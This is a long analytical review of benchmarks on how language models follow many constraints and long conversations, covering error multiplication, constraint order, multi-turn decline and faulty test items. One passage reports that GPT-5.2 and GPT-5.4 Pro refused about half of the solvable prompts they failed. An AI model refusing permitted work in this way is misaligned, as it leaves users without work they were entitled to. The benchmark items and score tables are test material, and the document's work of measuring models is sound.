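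|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 |

The effect also varies by constraint. Models always produced the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so 54% of the time across all list lengths. Their success at avoiding a forbidden word fell only from 98% to 90%. According to Vasileva, this is because some constraints require the model to keep track of something throughout the answer, while others need a single decision.

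These figures rule out the simplest form of multiplication, which assumes that each constraint stays as easy as it was alone. Vasileva still concludes that the collapse comes from accumulated errors, not interference, because failures in the same answer are nearly independent. That conclusion applies only to the second meaning of interference, and the published numbers don't fully support it.

### Whether the failures are independent

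The models met a lone constraint 70.7% of the time, but their per-constraint rate fell to 40.7% when they were given eight. If success on each constraint were independent at that rate, they would have met all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.407⁸). They did so 5.7% of the time, roughly 70 times as often. The 5.7% is close to 0.707⁸, or 6.2%, but that match is a coincidence and doesn't support independence, because the 70.7% rate didn't hold with eight constraints.

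Averaging over unequal models can produce a gap like this even when every model's failures are independent. If one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their average is 50%, which gives an expected rate of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, for meeting all eight constraints. But the strong model meets all eight in 43% of its answers and the weak one almost never does, so the true average is 21.5%. The same arithmetic applies if some prompts contain only easy constraints and others only hard ones.

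Vasileva's per-model table allows a correction for the first of these effects, differences between models. Raising each model's rate at eight constraints to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5. Differences between models therefore explain part of the gap, but 1.5% is still well below 5.7%.

If every set of eight different constraints were equally likely, unequal difficulty could only lower the average joint rate, by Maclaurin's inequality. Most sets would mix easy and hard constraints, and one hard constraint can make a whole set fail. Unequal difficulty could raise the average only if easy constraints tended to appear in the same prompts. The compatibility filter might cause that to some extent, since it discards most sets of eight.

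Vasileva tested the remaining possibility, that failures occur together, and found only a weak association on average. The phi coefficient, which is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, averaged 0.067 across 601 pairs of constraints, and just over half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an acrostic on a five-letter word needs five sentences, so a model that writes six breaks both the acrostic and any rule that requires exactly five sentences.

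A correlation of 0.067 sounds negligible, but eight constraints form 28 pairs. The third row of this table adds a correlation of that size for every pair and model, using a standard model of shared causes called the beta-binomial distribution:

| Assumption | Share of answers meeting all eight constraints |
|---|---|
| All models have the average rate, and failures are independent | 0.08% |
| Each model has its own rate, and failures are independent | 1.5% |
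| Each model has its own rate, and every pair of failures has a correlation of 0.067 | about 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

The published correlation probably understates the clustering in some models, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair. Results for individual models avoid this problem. With five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 met all of them in at least half of its answers. Its per-constraint rate was 80.2%, so if failures were independent, it would have met all five in about 33% of answers (0.802⁵). With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met all of them at least half the time, compared with a predicted 40%. Both models' failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain answers.

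Vasileva's notes suggest this happens because many constraints can fail at once for a reason unrelated to any of them. CSE tells the model to put its final answer between two tags, and when the tags are missing, the checker grades the whole response, including any reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. Refusals have a similar effect, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed. If each of Gemini's answers met either all eight constraints or none, that model alone would raise the 15-model average by about two points.

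The correlations are also only weak evidence that constraints never compete. If meeting one constraint made another harder to meet, the pair would tend to have a negative correlation, and only one pair had a correlation below −0.05. But the filter had already removed the pairs most likely to compete. Constraints clearly competed on a separate set of deliberately impossible prompts. When a required word contained the forbidden letter, models usually used the word anyway.

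CSE's results are mixed. Adding constraints lowered the pass rate of most individual constraints, which is evidence against pure multiplication, and the failures that remained were more clustered than Vasileva's summary suggests. Her advice to make models more reliable on each constraint doesn't depend on exact independence.

### Planning, correction and retries

A plan should help if the model merely loses track of a long list, and a second try should help if its errors are random. Vasileva tested planning, retrying and self-correction on three models each.

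Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan. Giving a model its own answer to check and revise raised the share of answers that met every constraint by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7.

Retries helped more. The model wrote five answers, and the prompt counted as passed if any of them met every constraint. If an answer passes with probability p and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

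1 − (1 − p)⁵

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 67% of the time. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the three models' success rates by at most 22 to 24 percentage points at any list length, whereas independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. The five answers were nearly always different texts, yet they tended to fail on the same prompts.

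This is evidence against the idea that failures are random slips. A given model seems unable to satisfy particular prompts, either because they contain a constraint it can't meet or because of how the constraints combine. Testing each constraint from a failed prompt on its own would help distinguish these explanations, but the retry experiment didn't do this.

Some of the decline came from limits on output length. In the planning experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-constraints rate fell below half at three constraints, and raising its output limit alone moved that point to five. In the main experiment, most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. More constraints give a model more to reason about, so a reasoning model with a small limit may run out of tokens on a task it could otherwise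 complete.

### Predicting joint success in ManyIFEval and StyleMBPP

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tests the multiplication account more carefully by making a separate prediction for each model and set of constraints. Its ManyIFEval benchmark uses each of 216 IFEval tasks with every number of constraints from one to ten, so a harder topic can't explain a lower score. StyleMBPP does the same for 500 short programming problems, with up to six style rules on matters such as indentation, line length and a licence notice. Separate tests check whether the code works.

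On ManyIFEval, for example, GPT-4o's per-constraint success rate was 94% with one constraint and 85% with ten. Raising the first rate to the tenth power gives a predicted 54% chance of meeting all ten constraints, and raising the second gives 20%. The actual rate was 21%.

The paper compares three ways of predicting the all-constraints rate. The first multiplies the pass rates that the constraints had alone. The second multiplies the rates they had in lists of the same length as the one in question. The third is a logistic regression that knows only the number of constraints, n:

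ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × n

P is the chance of meeting every constraint, and the values of a and b come from fitting the formula to a model's earlier results. The average errors for six models, in percentage points, were:

| Method | ManyIFEval, 5 constraints | ManyIFEval, 10 | StyleMBPP, 3 rules | StyleMBPP, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply rates measured alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Multiply rates measured in company | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
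| Logistic regression on the number | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The first two rows separate the two meanings of interference. Constraints are much harder to meet when combined, so success rates measured on each constraint alone are far too optimistic. Once the calculation accounts for this added difficulty, treating the failures as independent works well. The clustering of failures seen in CSE is largely absent here, perhaps because the constraints are easier and these older models had fewer ways to fail an entire prompt at once.

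The second method can't forecast scores, because it needs results from the same list length it predicts. The regression can, but it needs data on fairly long lists. Its error at ten constraints was 3 points with training data on up to nine constraints, and 15 points with data on up to five. Even a good forecast doesn't show why scores fall, because the formula fits the decline whether added constraints interfere or small error rates multiply.

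The licence notice may explain a result in StyleMBPP that looks like plain interference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within the length limit 97% of the time when that was the only rule, and 2% of the time with five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. The MIT licence, in its usual layout, has a line of 78 characters. A comment mark and a space bring that line to 80, one over the limit of 79. A model that pasted in the standard text would break the limit even if it had not forgotten the rule.

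Kutomanov cites the same result in a broader objection that even compatible constraints make the joint task harder when they apply to the same text, and that scores of this kind can't separate the effect of this added difficulty from that of a limit in the model when performance drops.

### When constraints get in the way of the task

Constraints can also interfere with the underlying task, but they hardly did in StyleMBPP. As style rules were added, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable, while the share that followed every rule fell.

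*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* suggests instead that added constraints interfere with solving the task. Its SustainScore measures how well models still solve a task once constraints are added, and they solved only 84% of the mathematics problems with required keywords. How much of the shortfall the keywords caused depends on how often the same models would miss the same problems without them.

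Kutomanov describes a larger effect in a 2026 experiment by Mittal, where a formatting requirement lowered one model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 93% to 27%. The result may differ from StyleMBPP's because most of StyleMBPP's style rules affect only the surface of the code, while a formatting rule may leave a model no room to write out its working.

Multiplying constraint pass rates can't account for harm of this kind, because the task isn't one of the constraints.

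### The order of the constraints

If each constraint had a fixed chance of failure, reordering the list would make no difference. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested this with 200 requests. They gave each request ten different sets of seven constraints and put every set in 12 orders, for 24,000 prompts. They ranked the constraints by how often models failed them and scored each order by how closely it ran from hardest to easiest:

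order index = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of constraints, C is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first, and D is the number with the easier one first. The index runs from −1 (easiest first) to 1 (hardest first). With seven constraints there are 21 pairs, so swapping two adjacent constraints in a list ordered from hardest to easiest lowers the index from 1 to 0.90.

Most models did better with the hardest constraints first. Llama 3 8B satisfied 53.3% of individual constraints when the hardest came last and 61.0% when they came first, and the share of responses satisfying every constraint rose from 1.95% to 3.5%. The effect varied widely by constraint type. Success rose from 28% to 67% on constraints about the answer's language but fell from 63% to 57% on constraints about how the answer begins or ends. When the user added the constraints one message at a time,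 the right order improved some models' results by about 25%.

The requirements are identical in every order, so the same answers are correct. The difference must come from how the model processes the prompt, which is good evidence that a constraint's pass rate isn't fixed. Multiplying the individual pass rates for a given order still roughly estimates the joint rate, predicting 1.2% and 3.1% for Llama's two extremes.

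CSE found that a constraint's position in the list explained less than 0.1% of the variation in results. This doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues, because Vasileva shuffled the constraints. Hard ones came early about as often as late, so any benefit of a hard-to-easy order would largely have averaged out.

### Measuring load in equal units

Constraints on the same text can make each other harder to satisfy. Kutomanov's October 2026 word-replacement test of GPT-4o mini avoids this problem, because following one rule never makes another harder. If the success rate still falls as rules are added, such interference can't be the reason.

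Each time the number of rules doubled, the odds of a correct replacement dropped by about a third (0.43 in log-odds). A 95% chance of success would fall to about 92.5%. The odds were also lower for rules later in the list. They barely differed among the first eight rules, but for rules 65 to 128 they were only about a third of those for the first.

Load depends on the share of words that need replacing as well as the number of rules. With eight rules, the model made about half of the replacements correctly in a text that used only eight different words. It made nearly all of them correctly in a text that used 64 different words, even though that text was longer.

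Although the rules were separate, failures also clustered in some requests, which were much harder for the model than others with the same load. If the model had a 95% chance of getting each replacement right in a typical request, it would have about a 63% chance in one that was one standard deviation harder. In a third of all requests, the model skipped lines or stopped early, and every replacement after that point counted as wrong. Longer texts and denser replacements made this more likely, but adding rules did not when text length and density stayed the same.

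This is the best evidence that load alone lowers a model's reliability, but it covers only one model, from July 2024, and one very artificial kind of instruction. The capacity of 37 or 38 rules also applies to ideal conditions, at the start of an answer to a short text with few replacements. Kutomanov doesn't expect other models to follow the same laws and didn't test the causes. The test leaves out what makes ordinary constraints awkward to combine, such as having to meet a word limit and avoid commas in the same sentences.

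### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better experiment would test one model on the same constraints in three conditions: each alone, each applied to a different paragraph, and all applied to the same paragraph. For example, a post about sleep could have four paragraphs and four constraints: exactly 40 words, only lowercase letters, no commas, and a question at the end.

| Version | What the model receives |
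|---|---|
| Alone | Four requests for the post, each with one constraint on one paragraph |
| Padded | The same four requests, each with extra sentences that ask for nothing, to match the length of the longer prompts |
| Side by side | One request, with a different constraint on each paragraph |
| Overlapping | One request, with all four constraints on the last paragraph |

The constraints should be ones that the model nearly always meets when each is given alone. Many of CSE's constraints are so hard that meeting eight at once is rare whether constraints interfere or error rates simply multiply. The tester would also need to run each version many times at the same temperature, repeat the experiment with other tasks, and rotate the constraints among the paragraphs so that position doesn't affect the comparison. The overlapping version would also need controls that apply each constraint alone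 to the last paragraph.

For each longer request, the tester would multiply the four constraints' pass rates measured alone, then multiply their pass rates within that request. If the model meets all four constraints as often as the first product predicts, small error rates are multiplying. If its joint pass rate matches the second product but falls below the first, combining the constraints makes each one harder to meet, but the failures are otherwise independent. A joint pass rate above the second product means that failures cluster, and reading the answers should show whether refusals or another shared cause is responsible.

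In the side-by-side version, no constraint limits how the model can meet another, so any loss there comes from having more constraints to track. Any further loss in the overlapping version comes from having to satisfy all four in the same few sentences. Several hundred answers per version would be enough to detect a fairly small effect. For example, if the presence of the other constraints lowered each constraint's pass rate from 95% to 90%, the rate of meeting all four would drop from 81% to 66%.

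## Whether longer conversations are harder in themselves

A model told to avoid commas may comply in its first answer but use them again by its thirtieth. The conversation is longer by then, but other things have usually changed as well. The user may have added constraints, the ban on commas is much further back in the conversation, and the model may have used a comma in its tenth answer and repeated the mistake ever since. Some benchmark builders still take such failures as a sign that long conversations are hard in themselves, so they add turns to make a test harder.

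Scores on SEQUOR, published in May 2026, fall steeply over 50 turns. But ten-turn conversations are no harder than four-turn ones on ComplexIF, published that November.

### How Canaverde and colleagues built SEQUOR

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, wanted constraints that people really use, so they took them from a collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023. A language model listed every condition on form or style that users had set. Each candidate then had to pass three tests, each based on 100 sample tasks and three model judges:

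1. **It applies widely.** Every judge had to find that the constraint made sense for at least 70% of the tasks. A demand for a Python function fails this test.
2. **Models don't meet it anyway.** When models answered without seeing the constraint, every judge had to find that at least 70% of the answers broke it. "Answer in proper English" fails.
3. **Judges agree about it.** All three had to give the same verdict on at least 70% of answers. "Write a creative response" fails.

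This left 1,446 constraints from real users, such as using no pronouns, replying only in Dutch, and always including emoticons.

For the tasks, a language model took 200 invented personas, wrote a daily schedule for each, and produced 50 questions that the persona might ask during the day. Each question has to make sense without the answers to earlier ones, so only the constraints link one turn to another. The same 200 sets of questions appear with five patterns of constraints:

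| Pattern | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Single | Sets one constraint in the first message and keeps it |
| Tuples | Sets three in the first message and keeps them |
| Replace | Sets one, then swaps it for a new one every 5 or 10 turns |
| Add | Sets one, then adds a second and a third, 5 or 10 turns apart |
| Everything | Adds to or replaces the constraints at random, every few turns |

Replace and Add each have two versions, which makes seven sets and 1,400 conversations in total. When several constraints apply at once, they come from 948 combinations of three constraints that passed a solvability filter. A combination passed if, for at least 70% of the sample tasks, at least one model produced an answer that all three judges accepted on every constraint.

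The tested model writes its own side of the conversation. A model judge, GPT-oss-120B, checks every answer, and a turn succeeds only if the answer meets all the constraints in force.

### What happened over fifty turns

Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was the best overall. The table shows how many percentage points they lost between turn 1 and turn 50. Replace and Add are the ten-turn versions:

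| Model | Single | Tuples | Replace | Add | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |

The average loss across both versions of Add was 63 points. The paper's abstract gives a drop of more than 11% with a single constraint, without specifying which models this covers. That is well below the 26-point average in the table.

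The larger loss with three constraints doesn't show that three are harder to remember than one. If a model meets a single constraint 95% of the time at turn 1 and 69% at turn 50, it loses 26 points. If failures are independent, its chance of meeting all three such constraints falls from 86% to 33%, a loss of 53 points, which is more than the 38 points the models actually lost.

The loss in Add is harder to interpret because it compares one constraint at turn 1 with three at turn 50. Each extra constraint also gives the judge, GPT-oss-120B, another chance to reject a good answer. In a separate check, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers that other models had written to obey a constraint. But its error rate in the conversations was probably lower, because Gemma 3 4B lost 93.5 points in Add and so must have scored at least 93.5% at turn 1.

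Comparing Add with Tuples is fairer once both have three constraints, which happens at turn 11 in the five-turn version of Add. From then on, Add has the lowest scores of any pattern. Forgetting older constraints can't be the reason, because at turn 11 all three constraints in Tuples are ten turns old, while in Add one is new and another is only five turns old. Collecting instructions from three different turns may be harder for the model. The model may also keep imitating its earlier answers, up to ten of which it wrote before the newer constraints applied.

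In Replace, average accuracy returned to about its turn-1 level whenever the user swapped the old constraint for a new one, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore did not make models worse at following an instruction they had just received.

Accuracy often fell faster after a constraint was replaced than after the first turn, so models seemed to stop following an instruction sooner when it came later in the conversation. At turn 50 of the version that replaced the constraint every ten turns, average accuracy was 23 points below its starting level, even though the latest constraint was only nine turns old. In Single, where the constraint was 49 turns old, accuracy was down 26 points.

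Replace also helps to rule out cut messages as the explanation for the falling scores. When a conversation outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, Canaverde and colleagues cut the oldest messages. In Single, those include the only statement of the constraint, so some of the failures may have been unavoidable. But scores also fell in Replace, where the current constraint is always recent.

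### How ComplexIF sets up its conversations

*ComplexIF* has a set of 1,245 items with verifiable constraints, which an automatic pipeline produces as follows:

1. Take requests from InFoBench, StructFlowBench and Multi-IF, and have a language model strip each one down to its topic.
2. Draw one to three constraints from IFBench, leaving out combinations that could never work.
3. Have a language model plan the user's side of a conversation of 4 to 10 turns. It asks only for content, so it can't contradict the constraints.
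4. Work the first constraint into the opening message and any others into later ones. A program discards the item if a number or quoted phrase has changed.
5. Have a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, play the assistant, and adapt each user message to what it says.
6. Draw up to eight final answers from the strong model, and keep the item only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

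The last step is a solvability filter, which 2,243 items passed. The builders then removed some of these so that each conversation length had 177 or 178 items.

The tested model receives the finished conversation and writes only the last answer. In one item, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that each sentence must begin with the last word of the one before. In the final message, the user asks for one more revision without mentioning either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

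A second set of 1,471 items covers matters such as tone and persona. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them as new versions of human-written tasks from an earlier benchmark, AdvancedIF. Each has one to 20 rubric items, with a median of six, and 529 also have a system prompt. Programs check about a fifth of the rubric items, and model judges check the rest. The eight-answer filter applies to this set too.

These are all-constraints pass rates for five of the 14 models:

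| Model | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | All verifiable items | Rubric set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 18.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 19.7 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 53.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 64.5 |

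The best model therefore passed fewer than half of the verifiable items. Of the 1,168 verifiable items analyzed, 36% were not solved by any of the 14 models, although a strong model had solved each one at least once during construction.

The average per-constraint rate stayed between 33% and 40% regardless of how many constraints an item had, which fits the view that small error rates multiply. But the filter may hide some interference, because it keeps a set of three constraints only if a strong model can meet them all together.

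The table is a little unfair to the Qwen models, which ran with reasoning off, while the Claude and Gemini models ran with it on. In a separate test, reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6, and the 9-billion-parameter version from 16.0% to 28.0%. Without reasoning, moving from the 4-billion to the 27-billion version added only about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened answers from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

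Scores on the rubric set also depend on the judge. When three judges graded the same answers, the average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The rankings were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.97, but the judges agreed less on individual rubric items (0.53 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A judge with a constant bias would shift a whole SEQUOR curve up or down, but it would be unlikely to make the same constraint look harder at turn 50 than at turn 1.

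### Why the two benchmarks disagree about length

*ComplexIF* found no sign that longer conversations were harder. The share of models that solved an item rose by 0.53 points with each extra turn (standard error 0.46), so the true effect per turn could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 1.4. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those from recent messages.

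The shorter range of lengths explains some of the disagreement. Spread evenly, the losses in SEQUOR's Single pattern would be 0.53 points per turn for the average model and 0.21 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The ComplexIF result, which covers a difference of only six turns, is compatible with a fall of 0.21 points per turn but not with one of 0.53. The losses in Replace also show that compliance with a constraint can decline within nine turns, at least late in a conversation.

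Differences in model strength do not fully explain why SEQUOR and ComplexIF got different results. SEQUOR's average includes some small, old models, and even its best model is lightweight. But ComplexIF also tested small models, and it found no consistent decline in performance within individual models as a constraint got older.

The earlier answers probably matter more. In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and in the poem example they all follow the rules, so a weaker model can imitate good answers. In SEQUOR, the earlier answers are the tested model's own, so it can also imitate its mistakes.

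ComplexIF's constraints are also much harder. Models met a single constraint only a third of the time, so most failures had nothing to do with memory, and forgetting could not lower scores as much.

The filter may also hide an effect of length. If the strong model failed more often on long conversations, the filter would have discarded more of them, and the remaining ones would be unusually easy. This bias is probably small, since the filter kept any item on which the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts.

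SEQUOR scores every turn, which also lets researchers compare a model's tenth answer with its first in the same conversation, under the same constraint. ComplexIF scores only the last answer, so researchers have to compare four-turn items with different ten-turn items, and they can't tell whether a model that failed at turn 10 would have succeeded at turn 1.

### What repeating the instructions shows

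Repeating all the instructions at the end raised scores on *MMMT-IF*, which suggests that models had lost track of some of them. Length alone needn't be the cause, because each of its 71 chats gains instructions as it goes on. They come from six categories, such as the first letter of every sentence or the maximum length of an answer, and each one stays in force until the end of the chat. When a chat already has n instructions, the chance of receiving another before the next question is

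1 − n/6

By this rule, a chat has on average three instructions by about turn 4 and all six by about turn 15. The fall in scores between turns 1 and 20 therefore combines the effect of a longer chat with the effect of more instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 100% of instructions in chats with one instruction and 74% in chats with six.

Repeating all the current instructions at the end separates the two better, because it leaves the number of instructions and the history unchanged. With this reminder, the share of instructions followed rose from 47% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 86% for GPT-4o, and from 77% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet could evidently meet six of these constraints together when it didn't have to find them earlier in the conversation.

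Models may follow instructions less reliably in longer conversations simply because more text separates the instruction from the answer, which can also happen in a single long prompt. Kutomanov reports that in Mittal's experiment with formatting rules, repeating the rules at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%.

### When the request arrives in pieces

Much larger losses can occur in very short conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits each of 600 complete requests from existing tests into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Each later message reveals at most one more fact.

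A language model plays the user and chooses which piece of the request to reveal next. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the pieces run out. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete request at once.

The experiment has a good control for wording, in which the model receives all the pieces as a list in one message. Models then kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the request had lost little information. Two further versions repeat what the user has already said. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

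| How the request arrives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with every message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, as in the second row, and the model has had extra chances to answer along the way. Its score is still 14 to 18 points lower. Only the conversation before the final message, which includes the model's own premature answers, can account for this difference. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early, and then relied too heavily on that solution.

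Length alone probably doesn't make conversations harder for models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable when 31 requests were split into just two pieces, and splitting them into as many as eight made little further difference. Scores also didn't fall on a translation task in which the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, because the model could translate each part correctly before seeing the rest. The problem seems to arise when a model answers a question before it has the facts it needs.

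Later work also found the effect. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, a 2025 paper on training models to avoid the problem, reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only about 60% as high when the pieces were spread over several messages as when they were all in one.

SEQUOR and ComplexIF have less of this problem because the model can already answer the user's question at each turn. They therefore measure a different difficulty from this test, although all three involve several turns.

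### Whether models copy their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests the effect of earlier errors directly. Models carry out a long series of simple steps, while the experimenters control the share of wrong answers in the history and measure accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, and larger models were no less affected. Length also had a separate effect, but it shrank as models got larger.

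Two details in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) limit how far this result applies. The effect of earlier errors disappeared when the models could reason before answering. The models also failed in the original experiment, where each step required looking up a number and adding it to a running total, but succeeded on a simpler task that only required adding 1 at each turn. How quickly models start to fail over a long series therefore depends on how hard each step is.

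In ordinary chats, a model's earlier answers can also make its later ones worse. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took real conversations and varied how much of the assistant's side four models could see. Replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping it in full. In one conversation, a user had received code for one method of plotting data and then asked for another method instead. When the model could see the old code, it carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new version, but it wrote correct code when the old code was removed.

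Deleting the assistant's answers altogether made quality slightly worse, since users sometimes refer back to them. About 36% of users' later messages needed no history, which is another reason not to assume that a conversation gets harder with every turn.

### A design that would separate the causes

Existing experiments each vary one possible cause of difficulty in long conversations. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) varies only length, by asking the same yes/no question at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives models the same split maths problems with and without their own earlier replies. A fuller experiment would vary length, number of constraints and earlier mistakes together.

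The sleep example could serve as its final request. Every conversation would end with the same message, asking for a short post about naps, and only that answer would count. The constraints could be no commas, only lowercase letters, and a question at the end. Before the main experiment, the tester would check that the model nearly always meets all three when they are in the same message as the request. The conversations would then differ in four ways:

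| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Turns before the final message | 4, 20 or 49 |
| Constraints in force | One or three |
| Where the user states them | In the first message, or three turns before the end |
| Earlier answers | All obey the constraints, or a third of them break one |

The tester would write the earlier answers in advance and make the faulty ones by adding a few commas or capitals to the good ones, so that the content stays the same. Earlier answers that follow the constraints may help the model comply even if it has forgotten the constraints themselves. To measure this effect, another version would include the good answers without stating the constraints.

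If length is harmful in itself, scores will fall between 4 and 49 turns even when the earlier answers are faultless and the user has only just stated the constraints. The recovery in SEQUOR suggests that they won't. If scores fall only for constraints from the first message, the problem is the distance from that message, and repeating the constraints at the end should raise them again. The tester could also paste the whole conversation into a single message. If the model does just as badly, the cause is the amount of text rather than the number of turns.

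Comparing compliance after conversation histories of the same length, with and without mistakes, would measure the effect of earlier mistakes. To see whether compliance declines faster with several constraints than with one, the tester should compare compliance rates per constraint. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% with reasonable confidence takes about 430 answers for each combination of settings.

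Finally, the model would write its own side of the same conversations, as it does in SEQUOR. If its answers contain about as many mistakes as the faulty history, and its score at turn 50 is about as low, then copying its own earlier mistakes is probably the main cause of the low score.

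## Whether a failed item shows a weak model or a faulty test

A reader can usually see why a model failed a request with one constraint, but when there are eight constraints and a model judges the response, the fault may lie in the model, the request or the marking. Benchmark builders tend to blame the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can revive old software, lists 28 defects in its own checkers, 24 of which rejected good work. In all but one case, the builders at first blamed the model.

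### How harder items become faulty ones

Each added condition is another chance to write something impossible or unclear. Four kinds of fault are common.

An item's constraints may contradict each other. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, a language model wrote an item that required the whole answer to be a valid JSON object and to end with a period. A JSON object ends with a curly bracket, so no answer could pass. Annotators changed the item to require only that the answer contain a JSON object.

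A condition may also be sensible in general but wrong for the task. Another *CCTU* request was about two appliances and needed two calls to the same lookup tool, which the item's constraints evidently didn't allow for.

Ambiguous wording is harder to spot. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a teacher's request for up to five jokes that "explicitly mention the numbers 1-10". It isn't clear whether the jokes must cover all ten numbers or each joke just needs a number in that range.

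Finally, a checker may reject a good answer. Models often put JSON inside a code fence, the marks that make a chat window display text as code, and a strict parser rejects valid JSON because of the fence. After a pilot audit changed 8.0% of the verdicts, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) made the checkers in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* ignore code fences and similar cosmetic differences.

Their benchmark also shows that when many items are impossible, part of a model's score depends on which instructions it breaks. Each prompt combines up to 20 instructions drawn at random from 22, and the benchmark keeps contradictory combinations because nobody screens real prompts for contradictions either. Anand and Chattaraj count 15 impossible pairs among the 231, nine of which include the demand for JSON. A prompt with 20 instructions leaves out only two, so 91% of these prompts include the JSON demand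 and at least seven instructions that clash with it. A model that outputs JSON can then follow at most 13 of the 20 instructions, while one that ignores the JSON demand avoids those clashes by breaking only that one.

Contradictions don't explain all the failures, though. A model that failed one instruction in each of the 15 contradictory pairs would still follow a quarter of the stack, but GPT-5-mini followed only a fifth.

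### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | Catches best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict table | Pairs of constraints that can never hold together | Clashes among three constraints, or between particular values |
| Human check | Odd or unclear requests | Errors hidden in the checking code |
| Validity check that reads the program | Differences between what the request asks and what the checker grades | Errors that the checking model doesn't recognise |
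| Agreement among judges | Vague criteria | Mistakes that the judges share |
| Keeping only solved items | Items that no sampled answer can pass | Valid items that are too hard for the filter model |

A conflict table is easy to use, but somebody has to decide what counts as a conflict. Anand and Chattaraj describe an all-lowercase answer as impossible in JSON, although JSON doesn't need capital letters. They also report a joint pass rate of zero for "exactly five bullets" and a section on assumptions, although the two instructions don't contradict each other. Perhaps the model listed its assumptions as bullets too, which took the total over five. The table can't show whether the model failed to count or the request left it unclear which bullets count.

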